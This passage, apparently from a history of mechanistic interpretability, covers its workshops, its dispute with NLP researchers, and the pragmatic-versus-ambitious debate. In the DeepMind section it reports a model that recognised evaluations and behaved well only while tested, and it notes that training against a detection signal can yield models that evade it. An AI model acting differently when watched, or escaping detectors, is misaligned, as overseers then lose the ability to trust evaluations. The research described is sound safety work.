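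The MIB benchmark was also presented as a poster at Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025. Its 23 authors include Geiger and Iván Arcuschin, who have both organised the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and four members of BlackboxNLP's 2026 committee. So people from the two workshops had agreed on a way to score the field's methods before BlackboxNLP used it for a contest.

In September 2025 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long, peer-reviewed agenda for the field. Of the last fourteen authors listed, nine were affiliated with a university, four with a non-profit or independent group, and one with the interpretability start-up Goodfire. These fourteen are only part of the author list, and a paper about a field's future will attract its best-known people. Still, the mix is close to that of the workshop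 committees, with a majority from universities and a substantial minority from non-profits.

Google Research also lists a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, among the posters at ICML's 2026 main conference. Two of the Vienna organisers, Fazl Barez and Geva, wrote it with nine others, including Saphra and Wiegreffe from the NLP community.

Researchers still post some work on forums. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports on a week of talks about a new research agenda that aims for statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it might fail. The agenda was still taking shape, and the organisers promised a full roadmap later.

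Researchers also publish negative results on forums. BlackboxNLP's organisers think careful checks of interpretability methods often lack a suitable venue because each check is so narrow. Their examples include a 2024 LessWrong post by Wes Gurnee on errors in a popular tool and a 2026 LessWrong post by Nanda and two colleagues on a method they found hard to use.

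## How researchers have received the workshop and the field

Most published reactions concern mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and few concern the workshop. *Mechanistic?*, by Saphra and Wiegreffe, is about the word "mechanistic" and the split between two groups of researchers that they think its muddled use reveals. They discuss the Vienna edition of the workshop only briefly, quoting its definition of the field and citing its speaker list as a sign that mechanistic interpretability and NLP researchers were drawing closer. In a footnote, they give it as an example of the new workshops that mechanistic interpretability researchers created while BlackboxNLP struggled to attract them.

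### Who counts as mechanistic

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic". In the strictest sense, research is mechanistic only if it identifies causes inside a network that lead from its input to its output. Many people use the word more loosely, for any study of a model's internals. Others apply it to any research by the mechanistic interpretability community, and some to all interpretability research, particularly on language models.

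When "mechanistic" refers to a community, whether a paper gets that label depends on who wrote it. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper known as ROME. But he put ROME itself, which used activation patching to edit a model, outside the field.

This annoyed NLP researchers, who had been using many of the same methods for years. For example, they had trained probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a piece of information from a network's activations. They had also learned that probes could mislead, because without suitable controls many seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later took up probes, and Saphra and Wiegreffe think this later work inherited several of the old problems, including weak evidence that the network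 uses the information a probe finds.

Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models' internal representations ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as part of the clash, but it is an awkward example because the paper seems to be the one on representation engineering, which the organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop listed as a strong non-mechanistic rival. The organisers and the field's critics apparently disagreed about who was in the community.

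Much of the evidence for the clash is social media posts like Belinkov's, which show that people were irritated but not how often mechanistic interpretability papers missed earlier results. The parallels between the two groups' methods are easier to check, and they are convincing. Saphra and Wiegreffe do acknowledge that some of the newcomers' work was new. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them operate together, and this excited NLP researchers too.

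Some of the neglect probably came from popular tutorials, which began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who relied on them would not have come across the older papers.

The two groups were also talking to each other. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers onto a panel in 2023 to discuss the divide, where Nanda made his concession about specialist NLP venues. Saphra sat on the Vienna workshop's panel the following July, three months before she and Wiegreffe published their criticism. In it, they credit the newcomers for the popularity of interpretability research and urge the two communities to connect.

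By then many NLP researchers had started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that incentives played a part, since students were keen on the subject and charities in the effective altruism movement, which worries about risks from AI, had given millions in grants for it.

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) wrote that academia had not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability". They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 960 items from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". The second search was narrower, and the Vienna workshop alone accepted four times as many papers that year as it found. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge, such databases leave out blogs and forums, and many researchers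 do relevant work without using the term.

The two accounts are compatible if the label spread among people who study language models but not through explainable AI, the much larger field that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka surveyed. They also think the clash with NLP researchers led to a productive dialogue. They give no examples, and their history of the dispute draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so their account does not independently confirm that relations improved. The shared panels are better evidence of that improvement.

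### A conference of its own

By 2026 the field had outgrown the space its host conference could give it. In June, Stella Biderman, of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and others asked online whether interpretability needed its own conference. Another proposal was to hold several narrower workshops. Biderman is an insider who sat on the Vienna panel and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so she was asking how to accommodate the field, not whether it deserved a venue.

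A separate conference could choose its own venue and would not have to make good papers virtual for lack of poster space. It could also publish proceedings, which would give authors formal credit that the workshop doesn't offer. But it would isolate the field again. Anyone with an ICML workshop ticket could walk into the Vienna event out of curiosity, and few such people would travel to a specialist conference. Belinkov made a similar point in 2023, when he asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP venues. He thought that meeting at common conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

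Narrower workshops would keep the field at the big conferences and make it easier to match papers with expert reviewers, but each would have to be accepted separately. Neu and Paquette compared proposals on similar topics against each other, so three interpretability workshops applying to the same conference would largely have competed with one another. Spreading them across conferences would help, and the vision workshop at CVPR was already an example. Narrower workshops might not reduce reviewing much, since authors can submit the same paper to several non-archival workshops. They still seem the easier option to try first, because organisers can drop an unsuccessful one after a year without losing much.

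### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that people worried about AI risk might one day abandon mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its funding. In December 2025, one of the field's best-known teams moved away from its original goal but stayed in the field.

The team, which Nanda leads at Google DeepMind, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead work on problems it thought mattered for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It would measure progress on "proxy tasks", which can be tested on today's models and stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It would also try the simplest methods first, including reading what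 a model writes while it reasons.

Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When the team subtracted that difference while the model ran, the model became less aware of being tested and misbehaved about 8% of the time.

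Sparse autoencoders, the dictionary learning tool the field had spent years on, did no better than this subtraction. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) more bluntly called the ambitious work "basically fucking useless" in this case.

The example is persuasive about this one problem, but Lindsey's team already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, and Nanda's team found that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Nanda's team also raise the possibility that the subtracted difference contained something related to misbehaviour, and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover, though they doubt this happened.

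The other reason for the change was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on the technique and at first judged it by how accurately it could reconstruct a network's activations. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more by trying the technique on actual tasks. For example, they had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly false.

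Nanda had already been moving in this direction in July 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had once hoped researchers might understand everything important in a model. He now expected that too much would always remain unexplained for anyone to rule out hidden deception. He didn't want people to abandon the field, because he doubted that any other method could rule out deception either, and he thought partial understanding was already useful. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal".

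### The case for ambition

Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Gao (2025) defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Leo Gao leads interpretability research at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. One of Gao's arguments is that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who understand why the fix works would have a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

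Gao also disputes the claim that progress in ambitious research can't be measured. In 2022 Wang and colleagues needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, and their explanation still left out other parts of the network. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas each of the earlier heads had 64 channels. But the group did this in new models trained to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the approach will extend to existing models, which is the step that matters most for the argument. Every interpretability method still scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers have devised.

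A sceptical reader asked Gao what full understanding would mean. The reader argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and could be certain of even one answer only by showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. If the goal is only more reliable answers than before, it isn't obvious how it differs from the pragmatic one. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, expressed a similar doubt in NBC News' *At AI's biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery* (2025), saying that large networks probably have no simple explanation that a person could follow.

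Another reader gave what may be the best reason to continue with ambitious work. If developers use a simple internal signal to find and remove bad behaviour, they also push the model towards versions whose bad behaviour the signal no longer detects. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the behaviour.

Nanda's team and Gao disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Nanda's team call reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't want everyone to stop working on it, and Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post. They differ over what additional researchers should work on and how to judge the results. Nanda's team think researchers doing ambitious work should have to demonstrate its value on useful tasks, while Gao would judge an explanation by how faithfully it accounts for the model's behaviour. Schwettmann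 thought both camps had only part of the answer, though she agreed with the pragmatists that research should be grounded in real behaviour and data.

Nanda's team accept that much of what they now propose is not mechanistic interpretability. Their proposal covers any work that uses a model's internals, even if it explains nothing, and any attempt to explain a model, even without using its internals. If others follow them, the label will become even harder to define than it was for Saphra and Wiegreffe.

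### Control or science

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the DeepMind team's plan. He doubted that people make important discoveries by first working out how a project will have an impact within ten years. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before developing them. Ngo feared that pragmatic interpretability would become engineering without fundamental insight, or an effort to gather evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

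Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied that most progress in the world is incremental. He also pointed out that what Ngo called "engineering" included much of what academics would call science. Ngo later clarified that he had aimed his harshest remarks mainly at other parts of AI safety.

Nanda's team had anticipated the objection and partly agreed with it. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, but think too many already do, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether an idea has led to anything testable. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they showcase is better evidence for Ngo's view than for this rule, because it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking final results, but not for guiding the research.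 Nanda's team reply that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so others can't count on the same luck.

Been Kim, who runs another interpretability team at Google DeepMind, drew a related distinction at the Actionable Interpretability workshop in July 2025. She used "interpretability" only for helping humans understand what a machine knows, and "controllability" for making the machine's representations more like ours. She and Lisa Schut had led an interpretability study in this sense, in which chess grandmasters learned a strategic concept from DeepMind's AlphaZero.

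At the end of that workshop, someone asked the panel how to interest researchers in other fields, who often doubt that interpretability is useful. One panellist answered that anyone who didn't believe in scientific understanding could add more GPUs, the chips used to train models. The audience applauded, though all the panellists then admitted that the matter was more complicated. The following month, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even as their successes multiplied.

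### Reactions from San Diego

The San Diego workshop met two days after Gao's post. At least one attendee thought the day was dominated by the argument that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno later built the Seoul programme around. In the blog post *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, boristhebrave (2025) recalled that the main talks either dwelt on the field's difficulties after the DeepMind announcement or offered a way forward. The blogger found this very interesting but "not the most uplifting vision". The blogger had some stake in the outcome as a new employee of Timaeus, which works on a mathematical theory of learning that speakers at the workshop counted among the ambitious approaches.

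stevinson (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, who presented three papers at the workshop, came away more cheerful. Favourite talks from the week included Olah's history of interpretability at Anthropic and Kim's summary of fifteen years of research in fifteen minutes. Two blog posts by people who were presenting their own work can't establish the mood of an audience of 600, but neither writer complained about how the organisers ran the event. The gloom in the first account was about the research.

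Observers outside the field had noticed that gloom too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's history of the subject, describes a field that had high hopes and tens of millions of dollars, but whose researchers were "confused and miserable" by 2024 or 2025. This is a caricature, but Nanda's and Gao's posts support the part about disappointed hopes.
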